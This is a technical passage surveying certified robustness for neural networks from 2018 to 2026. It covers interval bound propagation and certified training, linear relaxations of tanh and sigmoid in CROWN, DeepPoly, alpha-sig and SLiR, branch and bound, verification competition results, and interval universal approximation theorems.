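On three of the four rows, the crudest bounding method beat more sophisticated ones, though at 8/255 the results also list an earlier figure of 73.33%, which would halve the gain. At MNIST's larger radius, an exact solver that can run for ten minutes per image certified only 0.16 percentage points more images than plain intervals did, so training had removed nearly all the looseness that affected certification. At CIFAR-10's smaller radius, the gap was still 5.9 points.

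Training with interval bounds was also fast. On a small network, an epoch, one pass through the MNIST training data, took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds and two minutes with a rival certified method. The group could therefore train on ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes. The verified error at 1/255 was 93.87%, which is poor but better than the 99.9% of a constant guess. Ordinary error rose from 48.84% to 84.04%, a large increase in exchange for certifying about 6% of the images.

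All three architectures in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments used ReLU. The exact solver also depended on ReLU's two linear pieces.

### How the activation changes the width

The weights fix the pre-activation interval, and the activation then stretches or shrinks it. For an input interval of radius 0.1, the endpoint rule gives these output radii:

| Centre of the input interval | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid |
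|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.0071 | 0.0105 |
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0997 | 0.0250 |
| 2 | 0.1000 | 0.0071 | 0.0105 |

Tanh barely changes the interval around 0 and shrinks the one around 2 by a factor of 14. ReLU can shrink an interval only if it includes negative values. The sigmoid's small radius at 0 is less of an advantage than it looks, because its output range is also half as wide as tanh's. Tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, so either can replace the other without changing the final bounds if the weights and biases are adjusted to match.

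For small intervals, the output radius is roughly the input radius times the slope of the activation. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(x), which is 1 at x = 0 and 0.071 at x = 2. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the same slope, so saturation shrinks the gradients by about the same factor as the intervals. Ignoring the weights, five saturated layers, each with slope 0.071, would reduce a gradient to less than two millionths of its original size.

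Wide intervals cause a different problem. Tanh maps [−5, 5] to about [−0.9999, 0.9999], nearly its full range. Its slope at both ends is only 0.00018, so the worst-case loss produces almost no gradient for narrowing the interval. ReLU has slope 1 at the upper end of the same interval, so the gradient for the upper bound passes through unchanged. By this argument, a tanh network should depend even more than a ReLU network on starting training with a tiny ε, before its intervals cover both flat ends.

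Saturation could therefore help certified training or stall it. ReLU networks provide partial evidence about which happens, because a ReLU that outputs 0 over its whole input interval is also completely saturated.

### The parameterized ramp function

In 2021, Lyu, Guo and colleagues reported in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that more than 95% of the neurons in a normally trained network were unstable, with intervals on both sides of zero. In a network trained on interval bounds, most were inactive, or "dead". It makes sense that this training produces dead neurons, since they block every perturbation. But they also block every gradient, and a layer consisting mostly of zeros can represent less.

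The remedy was the parameterized ramp function, which gives each neuron a second flat region. The function has a small slope η below 0, rises with slope 1 from 0 to a bending point r, and is flat or nearly flat beyond r. Training adjusts r separately for each neuron. Small perturbations then have little effect on a neuron's output when its input is below 0, where the output is near 0, or above r, where the output is near r. With η = 0, the ramp is a piecewise-linear version of an S-shaped activation.

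They compared it with ReLU and with leaky ReLU, which has slope 0.01 instead of 0 for negative inputs. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for networks trained on interval bounds and also verified with intervals.

| Activation | Ordinary error, 2/255 | Verified error, 2/255 | Ordinary error, 8/255 | Verified error, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 39.22% | 55.19% | 58.43% | 70.81% |
| Leaky ReLU | 32.30% | 52.02% | 55.16% | 69.05% |
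| Ramp, η = 0 | 36.47% | 53.09% | 56.32% | 68.89% |
| Ramp, η = 0.01 | 33.45% | 48.39% | 54.16% | 68.26% |
| Ramp, η falling from 0.01 to 0 | 34.17% | 47.84% | 55.28% | 67.26% |

At the smaller radius, the leak alone lowers the verified error by 3.2 points, the second flat region alone lowers it by 2.1 points, and the two together lower it by 6.8 points. This fits the idea that saturation helps as long as some gradient still gets through. The best variant starts with a leak and gradually removes it, so the neurons can move early in training and their activation ends up completely flat on the left. On MNIST at the large radius of 0.4, the same variant lowers the verified error from 14.80% to 10.90%.

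The comparison is imperfect because Lyu and colleagues copied the ReLU figures from earlier papers and because the ramp adds a trainable parameter to every neuron. To address the extra parameters, they point to four larger ReLU networks from other work, none of which got below 69.56% at 8/255. More importantly, the ramp's advantage is much smaller with CROWN-IBP, a training method that adds tighter linear bounds early in training. With this method, ReLU reached 46.03% at 2/255 and 66.94% at 8/255, the ramp with falling η reached 45.74% and 65.19%, and leaky ReLU was worse than plain ReLU.

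The experiments didn't include tanh or sigmoid. The results make two-sided saturation look promising, but tanh differs from the ramp in ways that could matter. Its slope is 1 only at zero, and its tails flatten exponentially, with no trainable leak.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Training purely on interval bounds gives networks that are easy to verify but inaccurate. Recent methods therefore mix in adversarial training, which searches the box for a damaging input and trains on that. The loss at an input found by search can't exceed the true worst-case loss, while the interval loss can't fall below it. One popular method, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average,

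L = α L_interval + (1 − α) L_adversarial.

Another, SABR, computes intervals over a small box around the damaging input instead of over the full box.

Neither training loss is a sound bound on the worst case, but the final certificate is still sound because a separate verifier checks the trained network over the full box. The interval term's weight can be very small. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses a weight of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255, in a related method that averages logit differences instead of losses.

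The latest gains come from distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns partly from the outputs or internal values of an existing one (the teacher). In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used an adversarially trained teacher, which resists attacks but is almost impossible to certify. They trained students to match the teacher's class probabilities on attacked inputs, with an interval loss added. On all five benchmarks, their method, AD-CERT, has the highest certified accuracy (100% minus the verified error) of the ReLU methods they compared.

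| Dataset and radius | Intervals only: ordinary / certified accuracy | AD-CERT: ordinary / certified accuracy | Teacher: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87% / 98.26% | 99.25% / 98.53% | 99.47% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54% / 93.80% | 98.85% / 93.98% | 99.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% / 55.99% | 79.21% / 65.08% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% / 35.28% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 73.55% |
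| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% / 19.82% | 40.06% / 28.19% | 46.78% |

The loss of ordinary accuracy is negligible on MNIST, 9.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and almost 20 at 8/255. These figures understate the full loss, because adversarial training had already made the teachers less accurate than standard training would have. In De Palma's experiments the students lost 6.7 and 23 points in the same two CIFAR-10 settings. But the verifier could certify 64.4% of the first 500 test images for the 2/255 student and 35.8% for the 8/255 student, compared with 1.2% and none for their teachers.

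SortNet, which does not use ReLU, has the best result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% ordinary accuracy, both higher than AD-CERT's. It has a special architecture whose outputs can never change by more than the largest change in any input. It is behind AD-CERT on the other four benchmarks.

Much of the apparent progress among ReLU methods may come from tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that comparing single configurations is misleading, because each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. They automatically searched each method's settings and compared the whole range of trade-offs it could reach. The search often found settings that beat a method's published results on both measures. Recent advances looked much smaller than claimed, especially at larger radii,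 and no method was best in every case. SABR tended to be better at high ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy.

At 8/255, certified accuracy for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 has risen from 32.0% in 2018 to 35.8% in 2026. At 2/255 it has risen much more, from 50.0% to 65.1%. AD-CERT leads the next-best ReLU method at 8/255 by 0.32 points, which is less than the ±0.5 points of uncertainty De Palma found over six repetitions of a similar method. De Palma also notes that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the evaluation images, which probably inflates all the figures slightly.

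### A rare test with tanh

The interval formulas of 2018 covered tanh and sigmoid, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds tanh, sigmoid and arctan with straight lines. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, therefore goes too far when it states that bound-based training could handle activations beyond ReLU only very recently. The shortage of experiments is more likely due to the verifier that runs after training. Recent methods rely on it to make up for loose intervals, and most such tools work by splitting ReLU neurons.

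De Palma ran into this problem when replacing ReLU with tanh in a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The usual verifier did not support the network, so CROWN had to do the certification alone. Distillation helped with tanh too, raising ordinary accuracy from 71.29% to 72.38% and certified accuracy from 47.39% to 49.42%.

The ReLU version reached 81.55% ordinary and 64.60% certified accuracy. The certified figures are not comparable, because the ReLU network was certified with a stronger verifier. Ordinary accuracy does not depend on the verifier, and tanh was 9.2 points behind on it. It would be premature to blame saturation for this gap, because an 18-layer residual network in the same experiments, certified in the same way as the tanh network, reached only 74.01% ordinary and 53.63% certified accuracy. Moving away from the seven-layer ReLU network that the field has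 tuned for years seems to lower accuracy in itself.

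## Enclosing S-shaped activations between straight lines, 2018 to 2026

CROWN, which certified De Palma's tanh network, encloses each activation between two straight lines instead of two numbers. A line such as 0.8z + 0.1 still contains the pre-activation z, which is a weighted sum of earlier neurons, so terms that come from a shared input can cancel. They can't cancel in interval propagation, because intervals don't keep z. CROWN takes more computation than interval propagation, and choosing lines that enclose an S-shaped curve takes some care.

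### What two lines preserve

A linear relaxation of an activation f on an interval [l, u] is a pair of lines with

a_L z + b_L ≤ f(z) ≤ a_U z + b_U for every z in [l, u].

An interval is the special case in which both slopes are zero.

A network that adds σ(x) and σ(−x) always outputs 1, but for x in [−1, 1] interval propagation gave [0.538, 1.462]. On the same range, the sigmoid lies between the lines 0.236z + 0.495 and 0.236z + 0.505 (rounded). Adding these bounds for the two neurons, with z = x and z = −x, cancels the x terms and bounds the sum within [0.991, 1.009].

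The lines depend on l and u, the limits on z. Without limits, only horizontal lines can enclose tanh, and the best of them give the interval [−1, 1]. A line with a positive slope, for example, cannot stay above tanh everywhere, because it drops below −1 far enough to the left. The limits must also be sound. If a program draws its lines for [−1, 2] but z can reach −2, the upper line may pass below the curve there, and every later bound that uses it may be false.

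Interval propagation can compute these limits in roughly mn² operations for m layers of n neurons. CROWN normally uses its own lines to bound every hidden neuron, layer by layer, which gives tighter limits but takes on the order of m²n³ operations, according to *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

### How the sign selects the line

Suppose a later quantity is y = Σ aᵢhᵢ + c, where hᵢ = f(zᵢ). The sign split used earlier for numbers also applies to lines. Replacing each hᵢ with its upper line when aᵢ is positive and its lower line when aᵢ is negative gives an upper bound on y. Reversing these choices gives a lower bound.

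After this step, the bound on y is a linear expression in the pre-activations zᵢ. Back-substitution replaces each zᵢ with its weighted sum, which gives a linear expression in the previous layer's activations, and repeats the procedure until only the network's inputs remain. A final sign split over the input box then gives a numerical bound.

In a deep network, the upper bound uses a neuron's upper or lower line depending on the sign of the neuron's accumulated coefficient, which combines all paths from the neuron to the output. Suppose a neuron reaches the output along two paths that contribute 2s and −3t, where s and t are the slopes of the lines chosen in the next layer. If s = 0.8 and t = 0.4, the coefficient is 0.4 and the upper bound uses the neuron's upper line. If s = 0.4 and t = 0.8, the coefficient is −1.6 and the upper bound uses the lower line. A program that changes its slopes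 must therefore check the signs again.

### CROWN's lines for tanh and sigmoid

Tanh and sigmoid are convex to the left of zero, where they bend upwards, and concave to the right, where they bend downwards. A chord, the straight line between two points of a curve, lies above a convex curve and below a concave one. For a tangent it is the other way round. CROWN therefore distinguishes three cases:

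| Pre-activation interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | tangent at any point of [l, u] | chord between the endpoints |
| u ≤ 0 | chord between the endpoints | tangent at any point of [l, u] |
| l < 0 < u | line through the left endpoint that touches the curve at some d ≥ 0; the chord if d ≥ u | line through the right endpoint that touches the curve at some d ≤ 0; the chord if d ≤ l |

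(Two sentences in the paper's explanation mix up these cases, but its tables of parameters have them right.)

Take tanh on [−1, 2], which crosses zero. The upper line starts at the left endpoint, (−1, −0.762), and touches the curve where the slope of the connecting line equals the slope of tanh:

(tanh(d) + 0.762) / (d + 1) = 1 − tanh²(d).

This equation has no closed-form solution, but solving it numerically gives d ≈ 0.458. The slope there is about 0.816, so the upper line is 0.816z + 0.055. The lower line passes through the right endpoint, (2, 0.964), and is tangent to the curve near z = −0.770, which gives 0.582z − 0.199.

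The 2018 CROWN paper compared certified radii, the largest change per pixel for which the method could still prove that the label stayed the same. On MNIST networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the radius was 0.0258 for ReLU, 0.0212 for sigmoid, 0.0136 for arctan and 0.0118 for tanh. On CIFAR-10 networks with six layers of 2,048 neurons, it was 0.00114 for ReLU and 0.00055 for both tanh and arctan. The paper left out sigmoid on CIFAR-10 because those networks were much less accurate. Certification took roughly 20 to 30% longer with curved activations than with ReLU. The smaller radii for tanh could come from looser bounding lines or from networks that are easier to fool, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

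### Stopping the search on the safe side

A program approximates d by binary search. How it then draws the line determines whether the approximation should be slightly too large or too small.

If the upper line is the tangent at d, then d must be at or above the exact tangent point. For tanh on [−1, 2], stopping the search at d = 0.5 gives a line whose value at z = −1 is −0.718, which is above tanh(−1) = −0.762. Stopping at 0.4 gives −0.818, so the line cuts through the curve and the bound is unsound.

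CROWN's published parameters instead fix the line at the left endpoint and take only its slope from d. This reverses the safe direction for errors in d, because the line must be at least as steep as the exact one and tanh gets flatter as d grows. With d = 0.5 the slope is 0.786, and the line reaches only 0.418 at z = 0.5, where tanh is 0.462. With d = 0.4 the line is steeper than necessary, which is sound but slightly loose.

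Binary search keeps the exact d between two numbers, so the remedy needs no extra computation. For the upper line, the program should return the larger number if it draws a tangent at d and the smaller one if it draws a line from the left endpoint. For the lower line, it should return the smaller number for a tangent and the larger one for a line from the right endpoint. Rounding errors in tanh itself need separate treatment.

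### DeepZ, DeepPoly and VeriNet

Other verifiers draw different lines for the same curve. DeepZ (2018) describes sets of values by a centre plus shared error terms, a representation that needs the upper and lower lines to be parallel. Both have the slope

λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)),

the smaller of the activation's slopes at the two ends. The upper line passes through (u, f(u)) and the lower line through (l, f(l)). The proof is short. An S-shaped activation is nowhere flatter on [l, u] than at the flatter of its two ends, so f(z) − λz never decreases. It is therefore largest at u and smallest at l. No search is necessary.

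DeepPoly (2019) allows the two lines to have different slopes. If the interval lies on one side of zero, DeepPoly replaces one of DeepZ's lines with the chord, which is tighter. If the interval crosses zero, DeepPoly keeps both of DeepZ's lines.

VeriNet (2020) minimises the area between the two lines. The area under a straight line over [l, u] is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, so the best upper line is the one that is lowest at the midpoint. For tanh on [−1, 2] the midpoint is 0.5, just to the right of d, so the tangent at 0.5 is valid and optimal. It is almost the same as CROWN's line. The enclosed areas are:

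| Enclosure of tanh on [−1, 2] | Area |
|---|---|
| Interval | 5.18 |
| DeepZ and DeepPoly | 4.54 |
| CROWN | 1.113 |
| Smallest possible | 1.111 |

By this measure DeepZ and DeepPoly barely improve on the interval. But a small area does not guarantee a tight bound on the network's output. Take the earlier worked example again, with x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1]:

h₁ = tanh(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = tanh(x₁ + x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

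The pre-activations lie in [−1, 1] and [0, 2]. For the upper bound on y, CROWN uses the upper line for h₁, which is 0.816z + 0.055, and the lower line for h₂, the chord 0.482z. Together they give

y ≤ 0.816(x₁ − x₂) + 0.055 − 0.482(x₁ + x₂) = 0.334x₁ − 1.298x₂ + 0.055.

The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.389, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, so CROWN proves in one pass that y never exceeds 0.5. Interval propagation gave an upper bound of 0.762 and could prove this only after splitting the input box.

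The other choices of lines give these results, where CROWN's upper line for h₂ is the tangent at the midpoint and [0, 2] counts as lying on one side of zero:

| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.726 | 0.762 |
| DeepZ | −1.655 | 0.691 |
| DeepPoly | −1.655 | 0.342 |
| CROWN and smallest area | −1.632 | 0.389 |
| Best possible slopes | −1.523 | 0.283 |
| True range | −1.523 | 0 |

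DeepPoly gives a tighter upper bound than CROWN, although its lines for h₁ enclose about six times the area. CROWN's upper bound is largest at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where the pre-activation of h₁ is 1. There, CROWN's upper line for h₁ is at 0.871, while DeepPoly's passes through tanh(1) = 0.762. CROWN's line is much tighter in the middle of the interval, but this network's worst case is at the endpoint.

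### When lines are at least as tight as intervals

The same weakness can make linear bounds looser than interval bounds. For a network that only computes tanh(x) for x in [−1, 2], the endpoint rule gives the exact range, [−0.762, 0.964]. CROWN's lines give [−0.781, 1.687], although tanh is always below 1.

Lines are guaranteed to be at least as tight as intervals if three conditions hold for every neuron:

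- the upper line passes through (u, f(u));
- the lower line passes through (l, f(l));
- neither line slopes downwards.

On [l, u] the upper line is then at most f(u) and the lower line at least f(l). Bounding each neuron's contribution separately would give exactly the interval result. Back-substitution bounds the contributions jointly, and a joint bound is never larger than the sum of the separate ones. This argument assumes that l and u come from interval propagation or from the same back-substitution. DeepZ and DeepPoly meet all three conditions, and their bounds in the table lie inside the interval result. CROWN does not meet the conditions in general.

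As a safeguard for any choice of lines, a program can compute each neuron's bounds from both the lines and interval propagation, then keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. The result is sound because both methods are, and interval propagation adds little computation.

### Tunable lines

Since the best line depends on the rest of the network, a verifier can adjust the slopes to tighten the final bound. α-CROWN, introduced in 2021, did this for ReLU. An unstable ReLU lies above the line αz for every α between 0 and 1, so gradient steps can change α within that range without making the bound unsound.

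Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, extended the idea to the sigmoid with a method called α-sig. Each slope α between 0 and 1/4 occurs at two points of the sigmoid, at equal distances from zero:

z = ±arcosh(1/(2α) − 1).

The upper line is the tangent at the positive point, and the lower line is the tangent at the negative point. Each line has intercept β = σ(z) − αz, where z is its tangent point, so α alone determines each line. For α = 0.2, the two points are ±0.962, the upper line is 0.2z + 0.531 and the lower line is 0.2z + 0.469.

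α-sig limits the slope of each line. On an interval that crosses zero, the flattest useful upper line is normally the tangent at u, and the steepest is CROWN's line through the left endpoint. At each gradient step, α-sig adjusts the slopes, returns any that fall outside their allowed ranges, and recomputes the signs that determine which line each neuron requires. The tangent at u passes through (u, σ(u)), so the allowed range includes lines at least as tight as interval bounds. A search that finds the best slopes therefore cannot do worse than interval propagation.

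In the worked tanh example, the best upper line for h₁ has slope 0.482, between DeepPoly's 0.420 and CROWN's 0.816, and lowers the upper bound on y to 0.283. A slope of 0.420 for both neurons gives a lower bound of −1.523, which is exact.

On some intervals the sigmoid has only one best upper line, the chord. This happens when the tangent at u would pass below the curve at l, that is, when

σ(u) − σ′(u)(u − l) ≤ σ(l).

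The published condition has u and l where σ(u) and σ(l) belong. This looks like a misprint. As printed, the inequality never holds when u is greater than l, so on [−3, −1] a program that followed it literally could use the slope σ′(−1) ≈ 0.197 and draw the tangent at +1. At z = −3, that line is at −0.055, below the sigmoid's value of 0.047, so it is not an upper bound.

Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN on random, untrained networks with four sigmoid layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons each. The task was to find the highest provable lower bound on the sum of the outputs, with all inputs ranging over [−1, 1]. Each method ran for 300 optimisation steps. With 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, α-sig's bounds were better in every test, but only by 0.03 to 1.06%. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, they ranged from 33% worse to 28% better.

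Chevalier and colleagues attribute the bad results to the limits l and u, which they computed with plain interval propagation, while α-CROWN computed tighter ones. Ideal lines on an interval that is too wide can be worse than ordinary lines on a narrower one. The use of plain interval propagation probably also explains part of the difference in speed, which is much larger than the difference in tightness. α-sig took 0.10 seconds compared with 37 on the smallest networks, and 10 seconds compared with 83 on the largest.

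### Shifting a line until it is sound

α-sig needs a formula specific to the sigmoid. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, start from the slope instead. For any slope m, the line mz + b lies above f on [l, u] if

b = max over z in [l, u] of (f(z) − mz).

The minimum of the same expression gives a lower line. The method, called SLiR, in effect moves a line of the chosen slope up or down until it just touches the curve. Every slope gives a sound line, so an optimiser can choose any slope without losing soundness.

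For tanh, the maximum and minimum can only occur at l, at u, or where the slope of tanh equals m, which happens at z = ±artanh(√(1 − m)). Take [−1, 2] again, with m = 0.6:

| z | tanh(z) − 0.6z |
|---|---|
| −1 | −0.162 |
| −0.745 | −0.185 |
| 0.745 | 0.185 |
| 2 | −0.236 |

The upper line is therefore 0.6z + 0.185 and the lower line 0.6z − 0.236. The minimum is at the right endpoint. A program that checked only the two interior points would use 0.6z − 0.185 as its lower line, which is 1.015 at z = 2, above anything tanh can reach. (The main text of the paper prints arctan instead of artanh in this formula. With arctan, the upper line would be about 0.013 too low. The appendix has the correct version.)

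GELU has no such formula. For activations like this, SLiR approximates the curve with many short line segments, then uses a known limit on the activation's steepness to shift each segment until it provably lies on the correct side of the curve. It does this once, before the optimisation starts. Finding b for a new slope then only requires checking the ends of the segments.

Every slope is sound, but many are useless because some other line is always better. Kern and colleagues found that optimising the slopes without limits made the bounds much worse after the first step, so they restrict each slope to a range that excludes only useless ones. For the upper line of tanh on [−1, 2], the range runs from 0.071, the slope of the tangent at the right endpoint, to 0.816, the slope of CROWN's line.

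The comparison of SLiR with α-CROWN used 100 images per network. The sigmoid and tanh networks had six layers of 500 neurons and classified MNIST digits, and the GELU networks were convolutional. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of images certified before and after tuning the slopes. The sigmoid and tanh results use the exact formula.

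| Network | α-CROWN: before / after | SLiR: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, MNIST | 27 / 33 | 29 / 33 |
| Tanh, MNIST | 10 / 20 | 16 / 21 |
| GELU, MNIST | 64 / 70 | 72 / 75 |
| GELU, CIFAR-10 | 11 / 14 | 20 / 21 |

SLiR's lines are clearly better before tuning, but tuning removes most of its lead on sigmoid and tanh. It also took about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as α-CROWN on those two networks, including tuning. On GELU the gain over α-CROWN is larger, but SOL, an earlier general method without tuning, had already certified 73 and 20 images on the same two networks. The paper's headline figure of up to 7.8 times more verified properties matches its result for LiSHT, z·tanh(z), where SLiR certified 86 images and one competing method certified 11. That figure does not apply to tanh or sigmoid.

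The greater benefit may be simplicity. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for a set of activations that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN. Each hand-written case could introduce a soundness bug. Even α-CROWN's special treatment of tanh sometimes starts with loose lines, which in one example enclosed an area of 7.48, compared with 4.54 for SLiR.

### Branch and bound for curved activations

Even the best pair of lines leaves a gap around a curve. Branch and bound narrows the gap by splitting a neuron's pre-activation interval in two and drawing new lines on each part. The property holds if the verifier can prove it on both parts. A ReLU needs only one split, but for tanh further splits always narrow the gap.

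The choice of split point affects how tightly straight lines can enclose tanh. On [−1, 2], the smallest area between two enclosing lines is 1.11. Splitting at zero, as for ReLU, reduces the total area to 0.64. Splitting at 0.5 instead reduces it to 0.35, because tanh is nearly straight around zero and bends mostly further to the right on this interval.

Shi and colleagues introduced GenBaB in 2024. It applies branch and bound to general nonlinear functions, including sigmoid, tanh, sine, GELU and products of two variables. According to Chevalier and colleagues, it splits at points optimised in advance. It has tunable lines for GELU, sine and products, but its lines for sigmoid are fixed on each part.

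GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed a benchmark based on this work for the verification competition. It tests whether two small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 are robust to changes of 1/255 per pixel. Vision transformers are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The developers removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a plain CROWN-like method could already certify easily, and kept 100 per network. In 2025 α,β-CROWN certified 125 of these 200 instances within 100 seconds each, compared with 83 for PyRAT and 67 for NeuralSAT. The gain over plain CROWN is therefore substantial, but it comes from tunable lines as well as branching, and the difficult functions in transformers are not mainly S-shaped activations.

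### Sector bounds

Control engineers often enclose tanh between two lines through the origin. The ratio tanh(z)/z is closest to 1 near zero and falls as z moves away in either direction. On an interval [l, u] that contains zero, let m be the larger of |l| and |u|, and let k = tanh(m)/m. Then

kz ≤ tanh(z) ≤ z if z ≥ 0, and z ≤ tanh(z) ≤ kz if z ≤ 0.

This is a sector bound. The two lines swap places at zero, where z changes sign. A single quadratic inequality covers both cases:

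(tanh(z) − kz)(z − tanh(z)) ≥ 0.

Sector bounds help prove that a controlled system settles at an equilibrium because they are exact at zero, so the uncertainty vanishes as the system approaches that point. By contrast, CROWN's lines for tanh on [−1, 2] allow any value in [−0.199, 0.055] at z = 0.

Treating a sector bound as an ordinary pair of lines can produce false bounds. On [−1, 2], where k is 0.482, a program that always uses z as the upper line would give tanh(−1) ≤ −1, although tanh(−1) is −0.762. If the interval includes both signs, the correct upper bound is the larger of kz and z, which has a kink at zero. The chord of this function is a valid upper line, 0.827z + 0.345, but it is much looser than CROWN's 0.816z + 0.055. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the order of the two sector lines is fixed and they can be used directly in back-substitution.

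The sigmoid is 1/2 at zero, so lines through the origin cannot enclose it. Its sector bound instead applies to σ(z) − 1/2, and the steeper of the two bounding lines has slope 1/4.

### Results from the verification competition

The VNN-COMP 2025 competition had 25 scored benchmarks. The overview by Kaulen and colleagues lists sigmoid in four of them and tanh or GELU in none. The four cover networks for database and video-streaming systems (NN4Sys), digit recognition under realistic image distortions (Dist Shift), electricity grids (ml4acopf) and object detection (Yolo). The table shows how many instances each tool solved, by proof or counterexample. A dash means that the overview lists no result.

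| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 | 120 | 40 | – | 17 |
| Dist Shift | 72 | 72 | 72 | 71 | 72 | 54 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 63 | – | 39 | – | 17 |
| Yolo | 72 | 61 | 52 | 40 | – | 71 |

α,β-CROWN had the best or joint best result on three of the four. NNV's lead on Yolo needs caution, because one of its modes gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the report does not specify which mode it used there. On a separate ReLU benchmark, 19 of NNV's 190 claimed proofs counted as wrong once the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples. The table omits SobolBox, which solved 107 instances of NN4Sys and 57 of ml4acopf, because it relies on sampling and its developer describes its positive answers as unsound.

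All four benchmarks combine sigmoid with ReLU, and ml4acopf also contains sines, cosines and squares. They show that current tools can handle sigmoid inside practical networks, but not how much harder sigmoid makes the problem. The experiments with SLiR are more informative for tanh and GELU. In those experiments, the best method certified only 21 of 100 images on the tanh network.

α,β-CROWN won the competition overall in 2025, and Kern and colleagues list it as the winner of every edition since 2021. The organisers of the 2025 edition observed that the best tools were converging on the same design, linear bound propagation on graphics processors combined with branch and bound.

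## What interval bounds can prove in principle, 2020 to 2026

Better lines and more splitting tighten the bounds on a given network, but they don't show whether loose interval bounds are a limit of interval arithmetic or of the particular network. An earlier example suggests the limit comes from the network, since interval propagation gives loose bounds for σ(x) + σ(−x), which is always 1, but exact bounds for a network that outputs the constant 1.

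Less trivial functions behave in the same way. Let f be 1 for x ≤ 0, fall in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stay at 0 from there on. Two ReLU networks compute it:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x in [0, 2], interval propagation gives [−1, 2] for the first network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second. The dependency problem arises in the first network because it adds two neurons that share an input, but not in the second, which feeds one neuron into the other.

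### The interval universal approximation theorem

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, used a similar pair to introduce a general theorem: every continuous function has a ReLU network with nearly exact interval bounds. Let f be continuous on a closed and bounded set C, and choose any error δ > 0. Then there is a network N such that, for every box B inside C,

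[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

Here l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on B, and N#(B) is the interval that interval propagation computes for N. The right-hand inclusion limits how loose the bounds can be. The left-hand inclusion prevents N#(B) from being much narrower than the range of f, but imposes no constraint if that range is narrower than 2δ. If B is a single point, the theorem reduces to the classical result that networks can approximate any continuous function.

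N#(B) is a sound bound for N, but not necessarily for f. It can be up to δ too narrow at either end, so a sound bound for f requires widening it by δ at each end. The theorem also assumes exact real arithmetic, and floating-point arithmetic needs a separate version.

### Squashable activations

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to all activations that they call squashable. An activation is squashable if it never decreases and has different finite limits at minus and plus infinity, or if a network made of copies of it computes such a function.

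Tanh and sigmoid meet the definition directly because both are increasing and level off at each end, tanh at −1 and 1 and sigmoid at 0 and 1. ReLU grows without limit, so it needs the second route. The function ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. The same formula, t(1 − t(−x)) for an activation t, works for softplus and ELU, two curved variants of ReLU.

"Squashable" has a second meaning in *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025). There, an activation is squashable if networks with one neuron per layer can use it to approximate both the identity and a step function. This definition includes sine, which has no limit at positive or negative infinity. The paper's theorem concerns ordinary approximation and has no bearing on interval bounds.

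### Building the network in one dimension

The construction starts from the fact that a steep sigmoid is almost a step. Since σ(4.6) ≈ 0.990, the function σ(92x) is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as soon as x is 0.05 away from zero. The difference of two such steps is a bump. On a grid with spacing 0.1, the bump for the interval [0, 1] is

g(x) = σ(92(x + 0.05)) − σ(92(x − 1.05)).

It is close to 1 on [0, 1] and close to 0 outside [−0.1, 1.1]. A further step then sharpens it:

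G(x) = σ(92(g(x) − 0.93)).

Interval propagation gives these bounds:

| Input box | Bounds on g | Bounds on G |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1], on the bump | [0.980, 1.000] | [0.990, 0.998] |
| [1.1, 2], beside the bump | [0.000, 0.010] | [0.000, 0.000] |
| [−1, 2], covering the bump | [−1.000, 1.000] | [0.000, 0.998] |

On the third box, interval propagation treats the two steps as independent and computes a lower bound of −1 for g, a value g never reaches. This error barely affects the output, because the outer sigmoid is saturated there and maps everything from −1 to 0.88 to at most 0.01. Replacing σ(z) with (1 + tanh(z/2))/2 throughout gives the same construction for a tanh network.

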